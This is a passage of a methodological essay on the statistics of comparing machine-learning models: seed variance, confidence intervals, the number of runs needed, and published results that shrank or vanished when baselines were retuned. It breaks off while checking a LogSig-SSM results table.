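Variation between runs depends heavily on the task. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) analysed 25 BERT models that other researchers had pretrained with different seeds and then fine-tuned. Across three language tasks from the same benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on MNLI, 0.5 on SST-2 and 6.1 on RTE. A one-point lead is therefore about five standard deviations on MNLI but a sixth of one on RTE.

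They also examined 1,000 runs of one small image network. The standard deviation was 1.4 points, but the distribution had a long tail of bad runs. The worst tenth were at least 2 points below the median, and the worst run was 8 points below. A set of five runs has a 59% chance of including none of the worst tenth, so five runs often make a model look more reliable than it is.

Varying both the initial weights and the data order can produce little more variation between runs than varying only one of them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Standard deviations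 from five runs are imprecise, but the paper cites earlier work that also found that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation. Fixing the data order may therefore do little to reduce the variation between runs.

Whether the choice of test examples or variation between training runs adds more uncertainty depends on what researchers compare. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of finished vision-language models, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three evaluations of the same model, and treats the choice of test examples as the main source of uncertainty. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model repeatedly, variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Researchers comparing architectures need to account for variation between training runs, which someone choosing between two finished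 models can ignore.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ from one another. For n scores x₁ to xₙ with mean m, it is

s = √(Σ(xᵢ − m)² / (n − 1))

The standard error, s/√n, describes how uncertain the mean is. A 95% confidence interval is m ± t × s/√n, where t comes from Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. If researchers repeated the whole set of runs many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true mean. For five runs with a mean of 80.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, a paper could print any of these:

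| Figure after the ± sign | Printed result |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 80.0 ± 2.0 |
| Standard error | 80.0 ± 0.9 |
| Half-width of the 95% confidence interval | 80.0 ± 2.5 |

A table that prints standard errors for the new model and copied standard deviations for the baselines makes the new model look more stable than it is. A reader who mistakes the 0.9 standard error for a standard deviation would calculate an interval of ±1.1, less than half the correct width. Some software also calculates the standard deviation by dividing by n instead of n − 1. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) points out that, with three runs, dividing by n − 1 gives a standard deviation 1.22 times as large as dividing by n.

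With only three runs, t is 4.30 for a 95% interval, so intervals are wide. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a new looped Transformer with other models at 191 million parameters, using three seeds. The new model's loss was 0.0047 lower than a standard Transformer's with one seed, 0.0011 higher with another and 0.0064 lower with the third. The average is 0.0033 lower, with an interval from 0.0131 lower to 0.0064 higher, so three seeds are too few to establish a lead over the standard Transformer. They are enough to establish a lead over a plain looped model, because the new model's loss was lower by 0.0615, 0.0660 and 0.0716, with an interval of 0.054 to 0.079.

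### Running the winning configuration again

The best score in a hyperparameter search is partly due to luck, so researchers should retrain the winning configuration with new seeds and leave the original run out of the reported average. If luck raised the original run's score by 2 points, including it as one of five runs raises the average by 0.4 points. Testing the original run on separate data removes only part of this bias, because a seed that led to unusually good weights will probably raise the test score too. Researchers should also fix the number of new seeds beforehand, or they may stop when the average looks good.

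Training the chosen configuration with fresh seeds measures how well it performs, but another search might have chosen a different configuration. Akhtar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their one-seed search for Muon and AdamW. After a random search, researchers can check for this variation without running a new search. For example, they can divide 60 recorded trials into three groups of 20 and train the best configuration from each group with fresh seeds. Differences between the three configurations' averages, beyond what seed noise explains, come from the search.

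### How many runs to plan

The number of runs needed depends on the gap d that researchers want to detect and on the standard deviation σ between runs. For two models with equal spread, the usual approximation for the number of runs per model is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. For a gap of one standard deviation, n is 15.7, which rounds up to 16 runs per model.

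Pairing reduces this number. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the number of pairs is

n = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d²

With ρ = 0.75 and a gap of one standard deviation, n is 3.9, or four pairs.

Four pairs are too few in practice, because the formula assumes researchers know the standard deviation. If they estimate it from four differences, the average difference has to exceed 3.18 standard errors instead of 1.96. A test on four pairs then detects the gap only about half the time, and reaching 80% power takes seven pairs. The table compares the formula's approximate number of runs with the number a t-test needs.

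| Gap in standard deviations | Runs per model, approximation | Runs per model, t-test | Pairs at ρ = 0.75, approximation | Pairs at ρ = 0.75, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 | 16 | 18 |

The usual five unpaired runs can thus reliably detect only gaps of about two standard deviations or more. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), for example, first used five seeds on one noisy task and found no significant difference between the new method and the baselines. In a simulation, the chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference was 33% with 5 seeds, 69% with 10 and 84% with 15. With 15 seeds, the new method was significantly better than every baseline.

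*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about 10 seeds to estimate the standard deviation. Smaller pilots often underestimate it. In one of Knopov and Shvai's experiments, two-thirds of pilots with five runs per method led to a main experiment that was too small. Planning with the upper end of a confidence interval for the variance largely fixed this but required more runs.

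Researchers can pair runs of the two models by using the same data split, data order, augmentation and test examples for both. Initial weights are harder to pair because different architectures have different weights. Using the same seed for both models may not make even the data order match. If initializing one model uses more random numbers, everything drawn afterwards from the same generator changes, so the code needs a separate generator for the data.

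Pairing can help a great deal when the models are similar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a preliminary training stage on a language model with 3 billion parameters. Without that stage, the average scores for three seeds were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Adding it raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7, so the gains varied by only 0.2 points while the baseline scores varied by 0.5. Two different architectures may have less in common, so researchers should estimate the correlation between their scores from a pilot instead of assuming 0.75.

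### Comparing with a copied baseline

A copied baseline often comes with a mean, a standard deviation and a number of runs. These are enough for Welch's test, which allows the two models to have different spreads:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

t = (m₁ − m₂)/SE

degrees of freedom = SE⁴ / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

Suppose the new model averages 75.0 over five runs with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the copied baseline averages 73.0 over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.5. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2 + 1.25) = 1.20, so t is 1.66 with 5.2 degrees of freedom, below the value of about 2.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the new model's lead runs from about −1 to 5 points.

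More runs of the new model would hardly reduce the uncertainty of the difference, because even with an unlimited number, the baseline's five runs would leave a standard error of 2.5/√5, or 1.12 points. If it is unclear whether the source's 2.5 is a standard deviation or a standard error, researchers should calculate the result both ways. If it is a standard error, the uncertainty of the difference more than doubles, to 2.54 points.

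Welch's test accounts only for the variation that the runs include. If the baseline's runs used five data splits and the new model's used one, only the baseline's spread includes variation between splits. The test also can't correct for a different metric or a weaker hyperparameter search. Runs can't be paired without their individual scores.

If the baseline has only one run, researchers can check whether its score would be unusual for another run of the new model. About 95% of new runs should fall within t × s × √(1 + 1/n) of the new model's mean, where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is the two-sided 95% critical value of the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With five runs and a standard deviation of 1.0 point, this margin is 3.0 points, so a smaller lead over the baseline could easily be due to chance.

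This check assumes that both models vary equally, which can be badly wrong. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) removed some of the shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. The full model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.012 over five seeds, but one seed of a reduced model gave a loss about 0.47 above that model's average. Running the baseline a few times is much safer than guessing its spread.

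A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. To support that claim, researchers should choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models lies entirely within that limit in either direction. Knopov and Shvai applied this test to two training methods with two runs each and a limit of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The observed difference was 0.0056, but the interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, which was too wide to show equivalence. They estimate that even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance of confirming equivalence would require about 12 runs per method.

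### Several datasets at once

One dataset can dominate an average. In Akhtar and colleagues' benchmark, Muon's average reduction in test loss would fall from 12.33% to 7.77% without the long-tailed image task. A noisy dataset can also dominate the average's uncertainty. If five datasets each have a standard error of 1 point and a sixth has a standard error of 7 points, the standard error of the average is √(5 × 1² + 7²)/6, or 1.2 points, and the sixth dataset accounts for 91% of the average's variance.

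An interval can describe repeated runs on the same tasks or results on new tasks. Akhtar and colleagues resampled the seeds within each of four tasks and got an interval of 11.84–12.83% for Muon's average gain, which they note applies only to those tasks. Treating the four gains as a random sample of possible tasks gives an interval from −2.9% to 27.5%. This second interval is only a rough guide, because the tasks were not chosen at random and two of them use the same images. But a claim that Muon is better in general needs this kind of interval, and Muon's 20 wins in 20 paired runs don't make it narrower.

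Running more seeds also doesn't show whether a test set happens to favour one model. Knopov and Shvai point out that any such advantage stays the same however often the models are retrained. To estimate its likely size, researchers need to resample the test examples or draw new ones.

Counting wins prevents one large gain from dominating but, like ranking, ignores the size of the gains. It also needs more datasets than most papers have. If two models are equally good and ties are impossible, the chance that one of them wins on all n datasets is 2/2ⁿ. For five datasets that is 6.3%, so even five wins out of five are not significant at the usual 5% level. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gains by size, has the same minimum p-value. For the three to five datasets in a typical paper, Bouthillier and colleagues consider it more suitable to test each dataset separately, correct for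 the number of tests, and accept the new model only if it is better on every dataset.

### Models too expensive to train twice

Most measurements of seed variation in language model pretraining come from fairly small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two runs at the largest size, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss. Models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers.

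Other studies found more variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared architectures at 1.3 billion parameters and found large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds, even with the data order fixed. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their seed diverged, while none of 20 runs on clean data did.

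Researchers who can do only one large run can estimate the variation by repeating smaller versions. *The FID Lottery* (2026) supports this for one family of image generators, where the standard deviation between seeds stayed at about 1–2% of the score at every size tested. Language models may need more caution, because nothing like the two unusual runs in *PolyPythias* happened at the smaller sizes.

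Another substitute is the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between seeds also varied more between late checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Comparing checkpoints can therefore help identify noisy benchmarks and requires no extra training. It doesn't directly measure the effect of the seed, because the checkpoints all come from the same run.

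Scaling curves spread the compute over several model sizes instead of repeating the largest run. *ArchSpace* uses five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. With one run per budget, the four smaller runs add 44% to the compute of the largest, while a second run at the largest budget would add 100%. If two architectures were equally good and the runs independent, the new one would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning at all five budgets. A consistent lead is therefore some evidence against chance, although a tuning advantage would also produce one.

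Researchers can also calculate a confidence interval for the fitted curve. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fitted one formula to runs of four architectures at six budgets, then resampled whole groups of runs to get an interval. The estimated value of running a looped model's layers again was 0.46, with an interval of 0.41–0.53. Fitting the smaller and larger budgets separately gave 0.44 and 0.49. Such intervals depend on the formula being right. *M3* (2026), which trained each configuration once, warns that its intervals don't capture variation between runs.

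If a paper has only one run of each large model and no other evidence of how much results vary between runs, it can claim that one trained model beats another, but not that the architecture caused the lead.

### What to report

A results table and its appendix should give at least:

- the number of runs for each model and dataset, including any that failed
- what changed between runs: initial weights, data order, data split, search
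- whether the figure after the ± sign is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval
- the score of every run with its seed, so that readers can do a paired test
- whether the average excludes the run that won the search
- the difference between the new model and the strongest baseline, with a 95% interval and the method used to calculate it
- the source, number of runs and spread of each copied score, or a note that the source doesn't give them
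- the result on each dataset beside any average, and whether the average's interval covers seeds or tasks
- the GPU model and software versions

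## What happened when published comparisons were run again

Researchers have rerun published comparisons in many areas of machine learning, and in most of the well-known cases the newer model's lead shrank or vanished. These cases don't show how often published leads are wrong, because researchers tend to rerun the results they doubt. Suppose 30% of the leads in a field would vanish on a rerun, and researchers are three times as likely to rerun one of these as one that would hold. The lead will then vanish in 0.3 × 3/(0.3 × 3 + 0.7), or 56%, of reruns. If conferences are also twice as likely to accept a rerun in which the lead vanished, the share among published reruns rises to 72%.

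A selected sample can differ greatly from the rest. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) compared stored accuracies from a collection of image models with accuracies from fresh training runs. The stored scores were 12.8 points too low for the four models the study had selected beforehand, but 1.4 points too high for 13 models it had not selected.

### Recurrent language models in 2017

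Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs. The Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) held the best published results on several datasets, and the NAS cell came from an automatic neural architecture search. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next word a higher probability. The models had equal numbers of weights, and an adaptive search tuned the learning rate, weight decay, several dropout rates and the division of weights between layers. For the four-layer LSTM, this took about 1,500 trials.

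The table shows test perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, for models with 24 to 28 million weights.

| Model | Best earlier published score | Score after retuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |

The LSTM went from last place to first because it improved the most with retuning. Melis and colleagues think the RHN improved less because its developers had already tuned it more thoroughly, but they can't rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM. When they retrained the best configurations with new seeds, results varied by about 0.4 between runs, and they judged a gap of 1.0 to be robust.

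The LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell passes that test, but the LSTM had an advantage in the search. Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers, but the NAS cell with only one. With one layer each, the scores were 59.5 and 59.7, well within the noise. The experiment is strong evidence that tuning explained the newer cells' published leads, and weaker evidence that the LSTM is the better architecture. On Wikitext-2, a dataset about twice the size, the one-layer LSTM clearly led the NAS cell, though, by 65.9 to 69.8. On a third, character-level dataset, the LSTM and the RHN tied.

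### Recommender systems and small image datasets

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommendation methods. They could reproduce only seven, and simple baselines beat six of those. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 12 reproducible methods published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, could outperform 11 of them. None of the complex neural methods was consistently better than older techniques that also learn from data, such as linear models.

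The second study extends the first, so their findings aren't independent. Both results cover only methods the researchers could reproduce, so it is unknown how the other 11 of the original 18 would have compared with simple baselines.

In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared eight specialised methods for image classification with little training data against a standard network trained with the usual loss function, retuning both sides. The six datasets ranged from everyday photographs to skin lesions and medieval handwriting, mostly with about 50 training images per class. They gave each method 100 or 250 search trials per dataset, then trained the best configuration ten times. The standard network averaged 67.9%, behind Harmonic Networks at 68.7% but well ahead of the next method at 64.9%.

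They also compared their scores with published scores for three methods tested on similar data using the same network design. The published leads in this table are approximate because they come from rounded differences.

| Method and dataset | Published lead over the baseline (points) | Lead after tuning both (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks, CIFAR-10 | About 8 | −4.0 |
| Harmonic Networks, CIFAR-10 | About 6 | −1.7 |
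| Full Convolution, ImageNet | About 5 | −8.4 |

Most of the change came from the baselines, which scored 6 to 18 points higher than in the original papers. The specialised methods' scores changed by between −2 and +5 points. The original papers had used different random subsets of the data, and Brigato and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10's test set with a slightly harder version that contains no copies of training images. Neither difference is likely to explain an 18-point improvement in a baseline.

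The experiment favoured the standard network in two ways. Some specialised methods had extra hyperparameters but got no extra trials, and Brigato and colleagues had chosen the number of trials and the length of training using preliminary runs of the standard network. A longer search might have put one or two more methods ahead of it, but would have been less likely to close a gap of 3 points or more in the six-dataset average.

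### Architecture search

Architecture search methods automatically assemble a network from a set of building blocks. Researchers usually judge a method by the accuracy of the finished network, which also depends on the building blocks and the training recipe. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, separated these effects for eight methods on five image datasets. For each method, they used the same recipe to train eight networks found by the search and eight assembled at random from the same building blocks.

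On CIFAR-10, the best method beat the random networks by 0.69 points. Adding common training techniques, such as stronger data augmentation and longer training, to random networks raised accuracy by more than 3 points. Across all methods and datasets, the searched networks did worse than the random ones in 13 of 40 cases, and only PDARTS was ahead on all five datasets.

Yang and colleagues chose methods with available code and a search time under four GPU-days, so the results may not apply to longer searches. They also kept the hyperparameters each method's developers had chosen for CIFAR-10, which may explain some of the poor results on the other four datasets.

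Random networks are a weak baseline, since anyone could also search at random and keep the best. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a random search that stops poor runs early. It reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method at the time. On Penn Treebank, its perplexity was 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS, another method, still beat random search, but by less than earlier papers had reported. Some of those papers had allowed random search only a few evaluations.

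### Physics simulations in 2026

A dramatic recent case is *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, from October 2026. Neural operators are networks that learn how one state of a physical system, such as a fluid's velocity at every point, leads to the next. The Well's creators had published scores for two of them, FNO and a compressed version called TFNO, and for two convolutional networks. The new study tuned only TFNO, varying seven hyperparameters by hand and trying tens of configurations per dataset within the 12-hour limit.

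A model that always predicts the average value scores 1 on the error measure, and lower is better. The table shows six of the 17 tasks. A factor above 1 means the tuned model had the lower error.

| Task | Error after tuning | Published TFNO error divided by tuned error | Best published error of any model divided by tuned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh–Taylor instability (mixing fluids) | 0.133 | Over 75 | Over 75 |
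| Shallow water on a sphere | 0.003 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Sound waves in a maze | 0.023 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Active matter | 0.078 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Neutron star merger | 0.370 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Envelope of a red supergiant | 0.031 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The tuned TFNO beat both published operators on 15 tasks, and its median improvement over the published TFNO was a factor of 4.6. The improvement was smallest on several three-dimensional astrophysics tasks, where training was slow and some runs were still improving when time ran out.

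Readers could have spotted the worst baselines from the published scores alone. On the Rayleigh–Taylor task, all four published models had errors above 10, far worse than predicting the average. On a shear flow task, both published operators had errors above 1, which is also worse than predicting the average. A new architecture could beat these scores without learning much physics.

The study doesn't show that neural operators are better than convolutional networks. It took the convolutional networks' scores from the original paper, which had done little tuning of those networks either, and the tuned TFNO still trailed the best published model on six tasks. The study trained each chosen configuration with a single seed, so the small differences may be noise. It tested predictions only one time step ahead. It didn't rerun the published baselines, so it doesn't show whether anything besides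 the settings was wrong with them.

The time limit also affected the result. When the researchers repeated the search on the maze task with 36 hours per run, they chose a larger model with a lower learning rate, and the error fell by another factor of 4.7. The operator then outperformed the best published convolutional network, which had trained for at most 12 hours.

### Changes to the Transformer

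In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer and concluded that most brought no benefit outside the papers that proposed them. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test on 19 newer changes. They trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, using the same data, optimizer and learning rate for all. The main measure was average accuracy over 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the unmodified model averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

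Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven were in between. After correcting for 19 tests, Zhao and colleagues count two improvements as significant: Softpick (+0.9 points), which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm (+0.7 points), which rearranges the normalisation layers.

Even two may be too many, because the calculation treats the standard deviation from three baseline runs as exact. Allowing for its uncertainty, a single run has to differ from the baseline average by 4.30 × 0.208 × √(1 + 1/3), or 1.03 points, to be significant at the 5% level even before any correction, and no improvement is that large. Softpick's improvement is probably real, because two further runs scored 49.05% and 49.31%, close to the first run's 49.22%. HybridNorm had only one run at this size, and with 3 billion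 parameters it diverged with all three seeds.

Replacing the softmax function in attention with a sigmoid lowered accuracy by 16.1 points but made validation loss only 2.4% worse. Measuring only loss would have made the two models look nearly equal.

Zhao and colleagues used a fixed recipe, without tuning each change, to remove tuning as a source of differences. But a change that needs a different learning rate will look useless or unstable under that recipe. They also tested a simplified version of one change, HyperConnections, whose developers had reported gains in a far larger model. The results are good evidence of what happens when engineers add each change to a standard recipe without retuning, as many would.

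Zhao and colleagues trained seven of the more promising changes to completion at 3 billion parameters. All seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and each lead was larger than at 1.2 billion. However, all seven comparisons use the same single baseline run, so an unlucky seed in that run would have raised every lead.

Zhao and colleagues chose the 19 changes to cover the main parts of the Transformer, so the changes are not a random sample. They included only changes that had been published in enough detail to reproduce and had already been tested at least once at half a billion parameters or more.

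### Graphs, tables and forecasts

Papers on Graph Transformers, which apply attention to networks of linked items, had reported large leads over older graph neural networks. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) lightly retuned three of the older models for classifying individual items. As with the LSTM, the retuned models did as well as the newer ones or better, in this case on 17 of 18 datasets.

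*Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) moved to tasks about whole graphs. It retrained the graph Transformers in the same search space as the older models, but used their published scores because the new ones were no better. Using the higher of the two scores is good practice because it protects a rerun against the suspicion that it trained the competitors badly. The search could also add residual connections, normalisation and other components that the original "classic" models lacked, so a win for these models shows how well an old design performs with modern parts.

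On tabular data, more thorough tuning has helped the newer deep learning models. In *TabArena*, Erickson and colleagues tested models with default settings, after tuning, and after combining several tuned configurations. Boosted decision trees remained strong, but deep learning models caught up when they had more time and their configurations were combined, so a comparison with a short search would have favoured the trees.

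Forecasting results are mixed. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a time series responds to an intervention. A little tuning raised the scores of its simple regression baselines by 7 to 9 points but changed none of the conclusions. *WhatIf-Bench* chose the tuned versions on the test set, which favours the baselines. This makes a lead over them more convincing, as with the one-sided rule for search budgets.

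*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared pretrained forecasting models with classical methods on 36 kinds of simulated series. Google's TimesFM-3 kept its lead when the study added stronger classical baselines. It won 28 of 29 significant comparisons against an improved version of the Theta method, and all 29 against a combination of simple forecasts. But two other recent pretrained models did no better than AutoARIMA, a classical method that chooses its own settings for each series. Chronos-2 won 10 comparisons against AutoARIMA and lost 10, and TiRex won 9 and lost 12. Simulated series follow known rules, some of which suit AutoARIMA, so the ranking could differ on real data.

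### A lead that held against a retuned baseline

A later part of *Physics of Language Models* is among the best evidence that a small change in architecture can still help after careful tuning. It tests Canon layers, which add to each token's representation a weighted sum of that representation and those of the three tokens before it. They increase a Transformer's parameter count by less than 0.2%. The study trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and the smallest on 2 trillion as well. After a wide search over learning rates, it trained the versions with and without Canon layers at their two best rates.

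In all four settings, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the average of 13 benchmarks. With the better learning rate for each benchmark, the lead was 0.8 to 1.5 points. The smallest model with Canon layers, trained on 1 trillion tokens, also beat the plain model trained on 2 trillion, 58.9 to 57.7.

On ten benchmarks that Nvidia also reports, the study's baseline, a plain 8-billion-parameter model, scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's published model of the same size, trained on the same data. If the study had used Nvidia's score instead, the lead over the baseline at that size would have looked several times as large.

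The study has weaknesses. Canon's inventor ran it and used only one seed per learning rate for each model, because a single run of the largest model costs about $100,000. The new version also encodes word positions differently, so the extra layers may not account for the whole gain.

In the same experiments, Gated DeltaNet led gated linear attention, a simpler model, by 0.4 to 1.1 points across the three sizes. When both had Canon layers, the difference was at most 0.3 points, and the simpler model was ahead at the smallest size. Much of Gated DeltaNet's lead on these benchmarks may therefore have come from mixing neighbouring tokens, which either model can do with a few extra weights. Tuning alone would not have revealed this, because the simpler model had no component for this mixing.

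These results also complicate the negative findings of Zhao and colleagues. In an earlier experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, Canon's gain was smaller than the variation between seeds. It became visible with at least ten times as many tokens and better data, though the study doesn't show which of the two mattered. Zhao and colleagues used 23 billion tokens, so some of the changes they found useless might help in longer training. The second phase of *ArchSpace*, which trains 1-billion-parameter models on about 160 billion tokens to check whether gains persist, could miss small improvements for the same reason.

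### AI agents on twenty scientific benchmarks

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to test whether a hyperparameter search recovers most of the available improvement over published baselines, as it should if poor tuning were their main weakness. Each agent was given the best published model on one of 20 benchmarks, in fields from genomics to astronomy, and had eight H200 GPUs and 12 hours to improve it. The agents never saw the test data, and a separate agent scored their final models.

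On every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the published result. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, 10.4%. Zhong and colleagues ran it again on six benchmarks, this time letting it change only the hyperparameters. They also checked how the source papers had chosen settings for the 20 baselines. Ten had tuned settings, seven of them from an explicit search, and the other ten had fixed settings.

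| Benchmark | Baseline settings in the source paper | Gain with any change allowed (average of four runs) | Gain from tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Tuned | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (DNA) | Fixed | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark matter signals) | Fixed | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Tuned | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Tuned | 45.9% | 4.3% |
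| PFDelta (power grids) | Tuned | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning recovered nearly half the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the only two of the six benchmarks whose baselines had fixed settings. It recovered about a tenth on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta. Tuning improved Mars-Bench and PFDelta by more than DART-Eval or TIDMAD, but its share of the gain was smaller because other changes helped so much. Six benchmarks with different metrics aren't enough to determine whether earlier tuning had left less room for improvement.

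The study is evidence that tuning doesn't explain every improvement, but it gives little support to new architectures. Most of the agents' gains came from familiar engineering, such as different learning-rate schedules, larger models and standard pretrained networks. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced a standard object detector with an older standard one, and precision rose from 16.5 to 30.4. On PFDelta, the largest gains came from a new training loss. An architecture paper that beats a published score by 10% has therefore done about as well as an agent did in 12 hours, and the agent usually had no new idea. Newer agents would probably do better.

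Zhong and colleagues accepted only benchmarks with open code, room for improvement and a baseline they could reproduce, which left 10 of the 497 papers in one conference track. Half of these baselines already had tuned settings, but that share is probably not typical, because baselines that nobody can reproduce may be less well tuned.

### When a lead tends to survive

The size of a lead means little unless the reader knows how much tuning adds on the same benchmark. On small image datasets, tuning added 6 to 18 points to the baseline, and published leads of 5 to 8 points reversed. Canon's lead of about 1 point held because the baseline had already had its own hyperparameter search. Before trusting a large lead, a reader can check whether the baseline's score has improved since it was first published. If later papers have kept copying the same score, perhaps nobody has tried to improve it.

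How well researchers tuned the baseline matters more than its age. A short search cut the error of The Well's baselines by more than a factor of ten on several tasks, even though those baselines were only about two years old. Older baselines also have outdated recipes. The LSTM and the classic graph networks both improved with regularisation or components that became common later.

A lead on one dataset may not hold on others, particularly if the researchers developed the model on that dataset. The NAS cell came from a search on Penn Treebank. With one layer, it nearly matched the LSTM there but was 3.9 points behind on Wikitext-2. Testing on more datasets can also reveal a method's strengths. Harmonic Networks lost their published lead on CIFAR-10 but beat the tuned baseline on four of the other five datasets, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. They were the specialised method that did best overall,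 which rerunning only the original experiment would not have shown.

An independent rerun is more convincing than one by the model's inventor, but few of these researchers were entirely neutral. Li and Talwalkar had helped develop the early-stopping method that made random search look good. Anandkumar, who helped retune the two operators on The Well, is a co-inventor of both. The most convincing results go against the researchers' own interests. Barz and Denzler, two of Brigato's co-authors, had earlier proposed one of the eight specialised methods, a loss based on cosine similarity. It finished 5.2 points behind the standard baseline.

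Rerunning a random sample of papers would give a better estimate of how often published leads persist, and AI agents may eventually make this practical. For now, too many of their attempts fail. Salunkhe and colleagues tested agents on papers that came with code and data but no trained weights. The strongest agent reached at least a partial reproduction in 67% of runs, and the weakest in 27%. Papers that agents can reproduce are probably simpler and better documented than the rest, so counting only the successes would introduce a new selection bias.

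## A published results table checked step by step

The main classification table in the LogSig-SSM paper by Oury and colleagues (October 2026) has most of the problems covered so far, and the paper's appendices give enough detail to check them. The table compares sixteen models on six tasks from a public time-series archive. The models must determine a worm's type from its movements (EigenWorms), a liquid's alcohol content from a light spectrum (EthanolConcentration), and whether a heart sounds normal (Heartbeat). The other three tasks, MotorImagery, SCP1 and SCP2, use brain recordings.

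LogSig-SSM uses a tokeniser to condense a series before passing it to a Mamba network. The tokeniser describes each stretch of the series by its log-signature. At depth one, the log-signature records how much each channel changed. Depth two adds numbers for how pairs of channels moved relative to each other. The strongest baseline is D-LinOSS, a state-space model built from damped oscillators. It extends an earlier model, LinOSS-IM.

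| Task | Time steps | Test series | D-LinOSS | LogSig-SSM | Lead | Part of the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenWorms | 17,984 | 36 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| SCP1 | 896 | 85 | 88.9 | 88.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| SCP2 | 1,152 | 57 | 58.6 | 58.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| EthanolConcentration | 1,751 | 79 | 29.9 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 3.6 |
| Heartbeat | 405 | 62 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| MotorImagery | 3,000 | 57 | 61.1 | 59.9 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
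| Average | | | 68.0 | 71.7 | 3.7 | |

### Tracing the rows

Each row cites the paper that introduced the model, but the score often came from a different paper. Mamba's row, for example, cites the original Mamba paper, although its score is one of the six that match the 2024 paper by Walker and colleagues.

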